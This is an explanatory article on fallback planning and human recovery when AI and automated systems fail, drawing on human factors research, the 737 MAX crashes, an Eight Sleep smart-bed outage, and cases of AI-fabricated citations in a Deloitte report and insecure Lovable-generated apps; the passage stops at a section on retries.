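# Fallback Planning and Human Recovery When AI Systems Fail in Use

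## What fallback planning is, and why recovery falls to the user

Fallback planning means deciding, before an AI system fails, how somebody will notice the failure, what the system will do by itself, who can take over, and how to repair the damage. Much of what researchers know about it comes from human factors, the study of people at work with machines. That field began studying automation failures in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants decades before AI products reached homes. The people who build a system are rarely present when it fails, so whoever is using it has to begin the recovery.

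A failure of internet-connected beds in October 2025 shows the steps. Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a bed system that heats and cools the sleeper and can raise the body on a motorised base. At the time, the Pod depended on software running on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to a large part of the internet. AWS had a major outage at around 3 a.m. Eastern time on a Monday, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. Some beds kept heating and others got stuck in a sitting position.

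Owners first noticed the failure by feeling the change in temperature. One owner, whose post appears in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, woke up sweating at 3 a.m., realised that the bed had stopped cooling, and could not log in to the app. The next step was to stop the bed. Another owner's Pod was heating above room temperature and would not turn down or off. A woman mentioned by 404 Media unplugged hers, which stops the heating but does not lower a raised base. Owners could not repair the fault because it was in a data centre. Normal service resumed by Monday evening, with delays in processing some users' data, according to Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage*.

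The company's chief executive apologised and promised to make the beds outage-proof. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes the result, a Backup Mode in which the app connects directly to the bed over Bluetooth whenever the cloud or the Wi-Fi is down. Users can switch the Pod on and off, change the temperature, flatten the base, and silence sounds and alarms. The bed stores its data during the outage and sends it when the service returns.

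A breakdown is the point at which an AI system stops supporting what the user is trying to do, whatever the technical cause. A fallback mode is a planned, reduced way of working that takes over when normal operation cannot continue. Backup Mode is an example, whereas users who unplugged the bed were improvising. Recovery is everything that brings the task back to an acceptable state after a failure, including noticing the problem, stopping the system, taking over and making repairs. The task was a night's sleep, so a sleeper who unplugged the bed and found a blanket had partly recovered even though the product was still broken. The product was repaired on Monday evening, too late to help with that night's sleep.

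Developers can be absent in three ways. Often they are elsewhere, as Eight Sleep's engineers were, and can work on the fault but can't help the person who has it. Sometimes they did not foresee the situation. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) argues that operators are needed at least for cases where designers misjudged the context in which the automation would run. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door plug in flight, where a device opened the cockpit door automatically when cabin pressure failed but slammed it into a lavatory door, blocking the lavatory door. Or the developers may have stopped supporting the product. *The Big Problem With Smart Home Devices That Depend On Cloud Servers* (Bonnett, 2026) warns that a working cloud-connected device can become useless overnight. Users can reasonably wait out an outage, but waiting won't help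 once the company has permanently switched off its servers.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why the person left in charge is badly placed to recover. It is mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits.

Bainbridge argued that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to design the operator out. But designers also make errors, and she held that these can be a major source of trouble in operation, though she conceded that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them. Designers also leave the operator with whatever tasks nobody knows how to automate. These may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the operator may get little support for doing them.

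After automation, people still have two jobs. They watch the system, and they take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. For that person, a swinging dial could mean either that the plant is faulty or that the last correction was clumsy. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary running, because it happens only when something is already wrong.

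To take over, an operator also needs to know how the plant behaves and what it is doing at that moment. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall best what they use often. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators on manual plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has no time for this and must act on minimal information.

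Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, which leaves the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A harder problem is that the plant uses a computer because it controls the process better than a person, yet a person has to judge whether it is doing so properly. When the computer decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, and if the computer was installed because human judgement fell short, it is unclear how far to trust that assessment.

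Bainbridge put the whole thing as a paradox: automating the process gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. Her remedies vary with the speed of failure and the cost of stopping:

- Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
- Where a failure unfolds within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will serve, and if engineers cannot supply one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.
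- In between, operators can buy time with responses that they have drilled on a realistic simulator, and can keep their hand in by controlling the process manually for a short period in each shift.

She also asked that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault hides it until it is past control. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

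In *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Bainbridge's first irony is that the operator matters more as the control system becomes more advanced. She did make that point, as her general theme, but the first irony on her own list is that designers make mistakes. That irony is more useful for fallback planning, because a fallback mode is also designed and can contain mistakes of its own.

The paper is a short argument with little data, and the operators it describes were employees. They had a control room, colleagues, training, and managers who could order practice. Most users of AI products have none of these, so the argument is stronger for them, but most of its remedies are unavailable. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the argument to office work, where people now monitor AI agents, systems that take actions such as editing files or making purchases to pursue a goal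 set by a user. These workers at least have an employer who could pay for training.

### Which part of the task the machine does

Bainbridge noted that different modes of operation could be automatic to different extents, but she otherwise wrote as if a plant either had automation or did not. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described automation in more detail in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. At the lowest level for decisions, the computer offers no help. At a higher level, it suggests one option and waits for approval, and above that it allows a limited time for a veto. At the highest level, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

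Automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes covers all four stages. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software predicts future glucose levels, an algorithm chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it. The level of automation differs within one product. Many systems adjust background insulin without the user's approval but rely on the user to announce a meal and confirm the dose for it.

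Where a fault occurs affects what the user can still do about it. Rolling onto the sensor at night can press on the tissue around it and cause a falsely low reading. If the device only displays glucose, the user can doubt the number and check it with a finger-prick. But when the device also decides and acts, the pump may cut the insulin while the user sleeps, and the mistake passes through three more stages before anyone can question it. An overdose is even harder to correct, because nobody can remove insulin from the body. The user has to offset it by eating sugar.

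Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of a task is automated, counting both which stages are automated and the level of automation within each. A higher degree tends to help while the system works and, in many experiments, tends to hurt once it fails, though researchers dispute how far this holds for experienced professionals.

### The designer who cannot watch

Two books from the 1980s discuss the same problem from a designer's perspective. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores took the idea of breakdown from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A carpenter at work thinks about the nail and the board, and notices the hammer as an object only when it slips or breaks. Winograd and Flores concluded that designers should anticipate where such breakdowns will occur and give users something to do when they happen. They also thought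 this work could never be complete, because a program can deal only with the objects and properties its programmers specified.

For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of new users trying to make copies on a large photocopier with a computerised help system. She could hear them reason and see them point and hesitate, but the machine registered only a few of their actions, such as button presses. The help system compared those actions with its designers' plan of the steps a user would follow. When a pair did the expected thing for an unexpected reason, the next instruction followed the plan but misled them. Some continued for several steps without realising that anything was wrong, while others mistook a normal response for a sign that they had made an error.

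A person giving the same instructions would have seen the puzzled faces and started again. The designers had to make their guesses months earlier, so they had to build in any help a lost user would need. Part of this argument is weaker for current AI systems. A language model can process a spoken complaint, which the copier could not, and no programmer lists the objects the model can handle. But it still has access only to its inputs, and its developers are, if anything, less able than Xerox's were to specify in advance what it will do.

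### Four kinds of failure

A fallback plan has to start from something the user can recognise, and users seldom know the technical cause. It helps to sort failures by the situation in which they leave the user:

- Service lost. The system stops responding, or the user can no longer reach it. During an outage in August 2026, Google's smart-home devices silently failed to respond to voice commands, as Schenck (2026), in *Google Home devices should now be up and running again*, reported. The user gets no explanation, but the light stays off, and the loss is soon plain.
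- Silently wrong output. The system goes on producing answers or readings that look normal and are false, like the low glucose value from a squashed sensor. Failures that give no warning, in output or in action, are silent failures.
- Wrong action taken. The system has changed something in the world, by delivering a dose, moving a control surface or deleting a file. Noticing is then not enough, because somebody also has to stop the action and deal with its effects.
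- Use outside the design conditions. The system works as its developers intended, in a place or for a purpose they did not intend, such as a driving aid for motorways on a city street. Restarting or repairing it achieves nothing, since no part is broken. The user has to return to the conditions it was made for or do the task another way.

These kinds of failure overlap. A driving aid used on a road it wasn't designed for may steer wrongly, and a false reading leads to a wrong action when it controls a pump. Distinguishing them is useful because each kind calls for a different first response from the user.

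Human factors researchers have mostly sorted failures by mechanism instead. The best-known recent attempt is the taxonomy that Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson proposed in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) to aid research on how people cope when automation goes wrong. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lays it out in four columns, the first three grouped as automation-induced challenges. Elementary automation failures are faults in the automation itself, such as programming errors, broken hardware or loss of power. Systemic automation failures arise between parts, as when a bad sensor feeds a sound controller, when two automatic systems work against each other, or when automation runs outside its design basis. Human-automation interaction breakdowns include hidden modes of operation, misleading support, and designs that block an action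 the operator urgently needs to take. The fourth column, human and organisational slips and misconceptions, includes poor training, fatigue and faulty set-up.

The scheme's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft's MCAS system was meant to push the nose down near a stall. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that the original version acted when the measured angle between wing and airflow passed a threshold, the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as the conditions held. On both flights the angle reading was false. Skraaning describes the automation as working flawlessly as designed but still failing, because unreliable input made it uncontrollable. If automation failure were defined only as a malfunction inside the controller, neither crash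 would count as one.

The designers' planned fallback was for pilots to treat an MCAS fault with an existing checklist for runaway trim. But the failed sensor also set off other alarms and instrument errors, and the crews were already busy diagnosing those by the time MCAS acted. Van Paassen and colleagues add that a person watching the raw angle signal, which the cockpit instruments did not show, would probably have recognized that it was wrong, since an aircraft that climbs and accelerates normally is not stalling.

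In the taxonomy, a lost service is usually an elementary failure, and MCAS was a wrong action with a systemic cause. The taxonomy lists use outside the design conditions in almost the same words. Silently wrong output has no category of its own because it can come from either a programming error or a sensor fault that a busy controller conceals. Interaction breakdowns fit none of the four kinds of failure, but they affect whether a person can recover from any of them, as when the software blocks the one action that would help.

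Van Paassen and colleagues, who are among the taxonomy's critics, consider its categories a record of visible symptoms and propose four classes based on how automation works: basic failure, design-induced failure, coordination failure and systemic failure. They also offer a simpler test, under which automation fails if it keeps people from achieving the goals they are responsible for. Operators care about function, so any loss of support looks to them like a failure of the automation, whichever component caused it. The test comes closest to the definition of breakdown given above, and it counts both MCAS and the beds as failures without further argument.

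Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, asks who decides that a system has fallen short, and where the system ends. After an accident, the label "automation failure" leads investigators to examine the technology, while "human performance challenges" leads them to examine the operator's training. Neither leads them to examine the organisation that relied on people to monitor the system despite knowing how poorly people monitor. Chiou would apply several labels to one case, which seems right for recovery as well. An operator who does not know what to do may have had poor training, or a display that nobody could have learned from.

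Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* treats an automation failure as a failure of the whole system of people and machines, which either reorganises to work around the fault or breaks down. In one experiment, three-member teams took reconnaissance photographs from a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. When part of a display failed, the two participants passed each other the missing information and carried on. In other trials, a confederate of the researchers played an AI teammate that misunderstood requests. The participants could only repeat themselves until it complied, and in many cases they gave up and moved on without the photograph. Some assumed that they must be at fault, since the AI ought to know the task better than they did. Users who blame themselves have noticed the problem but misread its cause, so they are unlikely to turn to a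 fallback.

In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys the automation's state to the crew, both when the automation fails and when it performs as designed but an accident still follows. Mumaw writes that pilots need to know what the automation is doing, what its target is, what limits it, whether it is nearing the edge of its range, whether its data are valid, whether the result is reasonable, and how to intervene. MCAS fell short in nearly all of these areas, as did a bed whose owner had to infer an outage from the heat.

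The interface view covers many cases, especially silent failures, but it has two limits. First, a display can report only what some part of the system has registered, so a false reading that passes every check will appear valid. Second, the last item on Mumaw's list, how to intervene, applies only when an intervention exists. Until Eight Sleep added the Bluetooth connection, a clearer message in the app could have told owners why the bed was hot, but it could not have given them a way to turn down the heat.

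## How a failure gets noticed

Nobody can start a fallback until they notice that something is wrong. Automatic checks catch some failures, and people have to find the rest, usually while they are busy with something else.

### What automatic checks can catch

Health checks test whether the parts of a system are running. One program sends another a short request every few seconds and raises an alarm if no reply arrives in time. This catches failures such as a crashed program, a dead sensor or a broken connection. But the check ignores the content of the reply, so a server that returns nonsense on time still passes.

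Input checks compare incoming data with what the designers expected. The simplest checks reject impossible values. Others compare a reading with the ones just before it, with a second sensor, or with the model's training data. Comparison with a second sensor would have exposed the false angle reading in the 737 MAX crashes. Input checks can also detect when a system is used outside its design conditions. A driving aid, for example, can compare its position with a map of the roads it was made for. Input checks miss false data that look plausible, such as the low reading from a squashed glucose sensor.

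Many AI models attach a confidence score to each output, often a number between 0 and 1. Developers can set a threshold below which the system abstains, withholding the answer and either passing the case to a person or asking for more information. Abstaining reduces coverage, the share of cases the system answers, but also reduces errors among the answers it gives. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a threshold holds back 200 answers, 70 of them wrong. Coverage falls to 80%, and the error rate among the remaining answers falls from 10% to just under 4%. Somebody then has to handle the 200 withheld questions, including 130 the model had got right.

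This works only as well as the score tracks correctness. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, so one in ten of those answers is still wrong. Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, compute how probable each next word is, but a false sentence can consist of very probable words. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports promising methods but says that reliable uncertainty estimates remain harder to compute for LLMs than for earlier predictive models. One family of methods involves asking the model the same question several times and treating disagreement among its answers as a sign of doubt. This exposes guesses, which vary, but not a mistake the model repeats every time.

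A confidently wrong output passes all of these checks. When a chatbot invents a book, the server is healthy, the request was ordinary and the score may be high. Catching such errors means comparing the output with something outside the model, such as a library catalogue, a second source or a test that runs generated code. For many outputs, including advice, summaries and forecasts, no such comparison is available when the user needs it.

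### Where to set the alarm

A monitor built on any of these checks misses some real errors and raises some false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them (1%) are wrong. If the monitor catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 correct outputs, it raises 90 real alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of the 585 alarms are real, and the monitor misses the other 10 errors.

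A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a small share of them swamps the real errors. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other:

| Setting of the monitor | Errors caught | False alarms among correct outputs | Total alarms | Alarms that are real | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 60% | 1% | 159 | 38% | 40 |
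| As above | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% | 10 |
| More sensitive | 99% | 20% | 2,079 | 5% | 1 |

The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives an expected-value rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It combines the probabilities of misses and false alarms with the prior probability of failure and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. The same calculation can be used to set a threshold. If a missed error is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the three settings produce losses of 2,099, 995 and 2,030 units, so the middle one is best. The least sensitive setting has the smallest loss when the ratio is below about 13, and the most sensitive does when it is above 165.

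That calculation assumes somebody investigates every alarm. But a user who checks ten alarms from the middle monitor has almost a one in five chance of finding that all ten are false, and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. Once users ignore more than a third of this monitor's alarms, they find fewer errors than they would by checking all 159 alarms from the less sensitive one. Improving the AI makes the problem worse, because if only 0.1% of outputs were wrong, the same monitor would still raise about 500 alarms, and fewer than 2% of them would be real.

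In experiments, false alarms have tended to hurt people's performance on the task the alarm supports, while misses have hurt their performance on other tasks, perhaps because they had to watch the raw data themselves. In one driving simulation, 48 people used automatic emergency braking that missed hazards, worked perfectly or reacted to hazards that were not there. Drivers with less sensitive braking were more vigilant and did better in a potentially fatal failure. This shows that drivers adjust their attention to the mistakes they have seen, but it does not justify building brakes that miss hazards.

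False alarms can lead people to check a system more often instead of ignoring its warnings. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment in which 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances that could be real or false. When there were false alarms, the students inspected the automated systems more often but took longer to solve the problems. Diagnosis was their assigned task, whereas a user with other work has more reason to dismiss a warning.

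### Why people miss errors

A person has to detect an automation error, understand it and correct it, a process that McBride, Rogers and Fisk call error management. Their systematic review groups the factors that affect this process into features of the automation, the person and the task, and variables that emerge when these interact, such as trust. A person can detect an error but fail to understand it or correct it properly. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron summarises, pilots sometimes knew that the autopilot had failed but misidentified the affected axis, disengaged the wrong one, or switched off the whole autopilot when only part of it was faulty.

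Complacency and automation bias make people less likely to notice a failure. Complacency means checking too little on automation that has usually worked. People with automation bias tend to give the automation's output too much weight relative to other evidence. This leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows its wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and explained them largely in terms of attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

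A person handling several tasks has good reason to check least often on the one that rarely goes wrong. In a flight simulation from the 1990s, people steered and managed fuel by hand while either checking the engines themselves or supervising an automated system that checked them. According to Gawron, they detected 70% of engine malfunctions when checking the engines themselves, but fewer than 40% when supervising the automation. Pilots did better with the automation but still detected fewer than 60%. In a related experiment, people caught fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable.

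*Putting a human in the loop* had participants review an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance and adjust them if they wished. Participants adjusted 60% of the estimates with large errors, defined as at least 26 percentiles from the truth, and 64% of those with smaller errors. They also made smaller adjustments to the estimates with large errors. The gap in adjustment rates is small, but it is the opposite of what anyone relying on human reviewers to catch serious failures would need. Participants could not see the true values, so a large error did not necessarily look large to them.

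Fluent text also makes a failure harder to notice. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) notes that an LLM's answer can seem coherent and authoritative at first glance even when it is incomplete or wrong. Readers used to be able to take a clumsy sentence or a missing step as a hint that the writer was out of their depth, but chatbots rarely give that hint.

### Watching and doing

People who watch automation work have different information from people who do the task by hand. In experiments at the University of Illinois, Kessel and Wickens asked people either to follow a moving target with a joystick or to watch an automatic system follow it, and to press a trigger when the behaviour of the controls changed. People in active control noticed faster and more accurately. The researchers thought these participants could feel the change through the stick, but detection did not get worse with a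 joystick that had no resistance.

Ephrath and Curry found the opposite when they had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no visibility, with automation controlling both axes, one or neither. The pilots missed failures only on an axis that they were steering by hand. Gawron calls the evidence sparse and contradictory, but finds a reconciliation proposed by William Rouse eminently plausible. Rouse conjectured that controlling a system helps people notice a failure when it gives them clues and leaves them enough attention to use those clues, and that otherwise it only adds work. This could explain the conflicting results, because landing blind is harder than following a target with a joystick.

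Mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures when they were watching the system, and a second tracking task made them worse at it when they were controlling the system. If this carries over to office work, someone who reads or plans while supervising an AI agent is using the same mental resources for both.

Writing a report by hand is active control in Rouse's sense, since an author who looks up each source will notice when one does not exist. Someone checking a finished draft must choose to look up each source, and nothing in the text shows which ones need it. People who are passively watching also lose some situation awareness, which matters again when they have to take over.

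In either role, how conspicuous a failure is strongly affects whether and how quickly people notice it. In the 1968 study, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it made the aircraft drift. In a later simulator study, 24 pilots faced several malfunctions. They responded to a runaway roll within 5 seconds, but took between 13 seconds and more than 4 minutes to respond to a slow drift in the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude.

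### A single failure, or a slow decline

Laboratory experiments often include many failures, because researchers need enough data to compare conditions. This makes participants more alert than they would be at work, where the failure that matters may be the first one a user has ever seen. In one NASA experiment, pilots who had experienced more failures were better at identifying and diagnosing them, whatever the level of automation.

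In a recent air traffic control simulation, the automation therefore failed only once. The 192 participants had to prevent aircraft from coming too close together. Some used a lower degree of automation, which highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left participants to resolve them. Others used a higher degree, which resolved the conflicts itself, and the rest had both. The researchers compared the other groups with people who had only the higher degree when it failed:

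- With both kinds of automation, and only the resolving part failing, people detected the failure 23.6 seconds faster and the miss rate was 8 percentage points lower.
- With both kinds, and both failing, the miss rate was 15 points higher.
- With highlighting alone, and the highlighting failing, it was 42 points higher.

The highlighting helped as long as it worked. When it failed, people seem to have treated aircraft without a highlight as needing no attention. A monitor for AI outputs carries the same risk. In the worked example above, 10 of the 9,415 outputs that raise no alarm are wrong, and users who rely on the monitor have little reason to look for them.

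*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) also used simulated air traffic control. When the automation missed a conflict, people using a lower degree of automation resolved it faster than those using a higher degree. Resolution time includes both noticing the conflict and acting on it, so it cannot show how much of the advantage came from noticing.

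Time on task also matters. In an older flight simulation with a single failure in a 30-minute session, more people detected it in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. This was true whether people were doing several tasks at once or just a simple visual monitoring task, so competing tasks cannot fully explain the difference.

An AI system can also get worse gradually. A company may change the model behind a product, or users may bring it cases that differ increasingly from its training data. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse an aid must get before people report it. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with help from an automated aid. They first learned the aid's reliability, either 75% or 90%, in a training phase that usually lasted 60 trials.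 Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without announcement. Participants checked each output and pressed a button marked "Failure" when they first judged that the aid had become worse. Each person completed 12 such scenarios, in which the aid's errors were either false alarms or misses.

The researchers then estimated the detection threshold, the drop at which half of the participants would have reported a failure by a given trial:

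| Trials completed | Drop needed from 75% reliability | Drop needed from 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The two conditions differ reliably only from 80 trials onwards. By then, people who had started with the better aid needed a larger drop before they reported it, even though a drop of a given size should be easier to detect when the aid starts out more reliable. A fall from 90% to 85% raises the expected errors per hundred from 10 to 15, and a count of 10 typically varies by about 3 by chance. A fall from 75% to 70% raises the expected errors from 25 to 30, and a count of 25 typically varies by about 4. Tan and colleagues suggest that early reliability sets a strong expectation, so people put the first extra errors down to chance.

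Part of the difference in thresholds, however, may reflect a greater readiness to press the button rather than better detection. The fitted curves imply that, even when nothing had changed, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a failure by the hundredth trial in the 75% condition, compared with about 9% in the 90% condition.

Participants in this experiment knew that the aid might get worse, checked every output and had nothing else to do. An ordinary user, who has no baseline phase and no "Failure" button, would probably need a larger drop in performance or more time to notice a failure.

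### Displays that are meant to help

A display could in principle point people to the outputs that need checking. In the 1968 autopilot study, pilots missed fewer failures when they had a caution light that signaled faults the equipment had detected. Displays for AI systems usually give weaker information, such as an estimate that an answer might be wrong, and recent tests of them have produced mixed results.

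*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing an LLM's uncertainty to people making decisions with its help. Token-level cues, which mark individual words or pieces of words, led participants to agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. One possible reason is that marking a few doubtful words makes the unmarked ones look verified, as the missing highlight did in air traffic control. A single rating for the whole output made participants less confident in their final answers. Relation-level cues, which fall between the other two in detail, had the same effect, but participants who saw them also followed fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They consulted the uncertainty display instead of an independent source, although it came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

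In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, showing people more about how an aid works did not help either. An aid called Caskade recommended manoeuvres, and on eight trials it recommended the worse option. Participants with the transparency display followed the bad advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that transparency did harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit. Participants did seem to sense some of the errors, since they accepted about 57% of the aid's wrong recommendations and 75% of its right ones.

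Another approach is to teach users beforehand where a model tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) grouped the items in two datasets by their labels and found groups that were both sizeable and error-prone, which shows that there are failure patterns people could learn. In a user study, teaching these patterns helped people anticipate when the model was likely to be wrong, but did not improve the joint accuracy of person and model. Stringham and colleagues regard anticipation as the better measure of teaching. Knowing that a question is risky does not give the user a correct answer, but it could tell them when to switch to a fallback.

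Software can also look for signs that the user has stopped checking the AI's replies. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted misinformation in a chatbot's replies, imitating hallucinations (invented facts), outdated information and the effects of malicious instructions hidden in text. It measured how much of the misinformation reached people's final work. People who relied heavily on the chatbot tended to skim the reply and paste it whole, and they kept returning to it during the task. More careful users read it through and copied only the parts they needed. A program could use such patterns to interrupt someone in time to check, although users would soon treat a prompt after every paste as another false alarm.

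### Errors that outsiders found

There were 152 undetected failures in one study of 695 incidents. In two recent cases, someone other than the maker or the customer noticed the failure.

The first began in December 2024, when Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. The contract was worth A$440,000, or about US$290,000 (Newsday, 2025). Deloitte's final 237-page report was dated 4 July 2025 and appeared on the department's website that month. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, came across a reference to a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book and suspected that AI had made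 it up.

On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors, which the department later released under freedom of information law. The report cited two books that Crawford confirmed did not exist, one of them on five pages. Both citations gave a real publisher, a year and page numbers, and the titles resembled blog posts Crawford had written. Another citation gave a real article by Terry Carney a false title. A quick check that the journal and volume existed would have missed that error. The report also contained a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

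The journalist's message came seven weeks after the date on the report, and apparently neither Deloitte nor the department had noticed the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI tools for analysing computer code. In its letter of 8 September, Deloitte said it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. These look like clerical tasks, the kind people check least. The department asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. The department also wrote that the errors put the credibility of the whole analysis at risk. Deloitte then sent corrected versions on 26 September and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

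Those citations could have passed every automatic check described above. A library catalogue search would have shown that the books did not exist, and one reader who knew the field recognised that they were invented. Few reports have such a reader, and the client had hired Deloitte for outside expertise.

The second case concerns Lovable, a platform on which users describe an app in ordinary language and an AI model writes the code. In February 2026 the technology entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined one app that Lovable had featured on its showcase page. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* reports that Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical. The worst was a reversed check in the login code, which blocked logged-in users and gave strangers full access. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, according to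 The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (2026).

Half of that fault should have been obvious, because legitimate users would find themselves locked out. The dangerous half, which let strangers in, was hard to notice because the pages appeared to work normally. Finding it requires trying something that should fail, such as opening a student's record without logging in. An experienced programmer would do this routinely, but many of Lovable's customers are not programmers, and much of the product's appeal is that they can build an app without reading its code. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports the company's position that users are responsible for dealing with security issues before they publish, which leaves the checking to people who are often poorly equipped to do it.

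Khan reported the findings through Lovable's support channel, and the company closed the ticket without a reply. On 3 March another researcher reported a different flaw, which let anyone with a free account read other users' source code and database passwords. Lovable fixed it for new projects but not for existing ones, and closed a follow-up report as a duplicate. It later said that HackerOne, the firm handling its vulnerability reports, had closed reports because staff there thought chats in public projects were meant to be visible. When the researcher went public on 20 April, 48 days after the first report, older projects were still exposed. In both cases someone had told the company about the failure, but the people who ran the affected apps still had no warning.

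## What the system can do by itself when it cannot continue

A system that has detected its own failure can respond before any person does. Its designers can plan several fallback modes and put them in order, starting with the one that usually costs the user least:

| Fallback mode | What triggers it | What the user loses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | One request fails or gets no reply | A few seconds | A brief fault, and a request that is harmless to repeat |
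| Switch to another model | Retries keep failing | Familiar behaviour, often some quality | A second model with spare capacity that the same fault has not disabled |
| Switch to a simpler, non-AI method | No suitable model is available, or the model's confidence is too low | Flexibility, and answers to unusual requests | An older method that somebody still maintains |
| Narrow the task | Some functions have failed and others still work | The failed functions | Knowing which parts still work |
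| Save the work and pause | Nothing available can do the task, and waiting is harmless | Time | Storage that survives the failure, and a record of what is already done |
| Stop in a safe state | Carrying on could cause harm | The whole service | Power, brakes, and somewhere safe to stop |

The system does not have to go through the list in order. A robot arm about to hit somebody should stop at once, and a device that has lost its internet connection gains nothing by trying one online model after another. A fallback mode works only if the things it depends on still work after the failure. The Bluetooth link to Eight Sleep's beds, for example, still works when the cloud is down.

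In Microsoft's guidance for designers of AI products, a system that becomes too uncertain to act switches to an older technology, a simpler version of itself or a person. A confidently wrong answer therefore does not trigger a fallback. The guidance cites Katz's back-off model, a 1980s method for predicting the next word in a text from the words before it. When a long sequence of words is too rare in the data to support an estimate, the method uses a shorter sequence, which carries less context but occurs more often. Microsoft warns that a fallback can come too late or fail to address the original problem.

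### Retries and circuit breakers

Many faults last only a second or two, so a system can reasonably start by trying again. But a retry can repeat an action that has already succeeded. If an AI agent orders a train ticket and gets no reply, the order may have failed, or it may have gone through and the confirmation was lost. In the second case, a retry buys another ticket. Programmers prevent this by giving each order a unique number, so the seller's server can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

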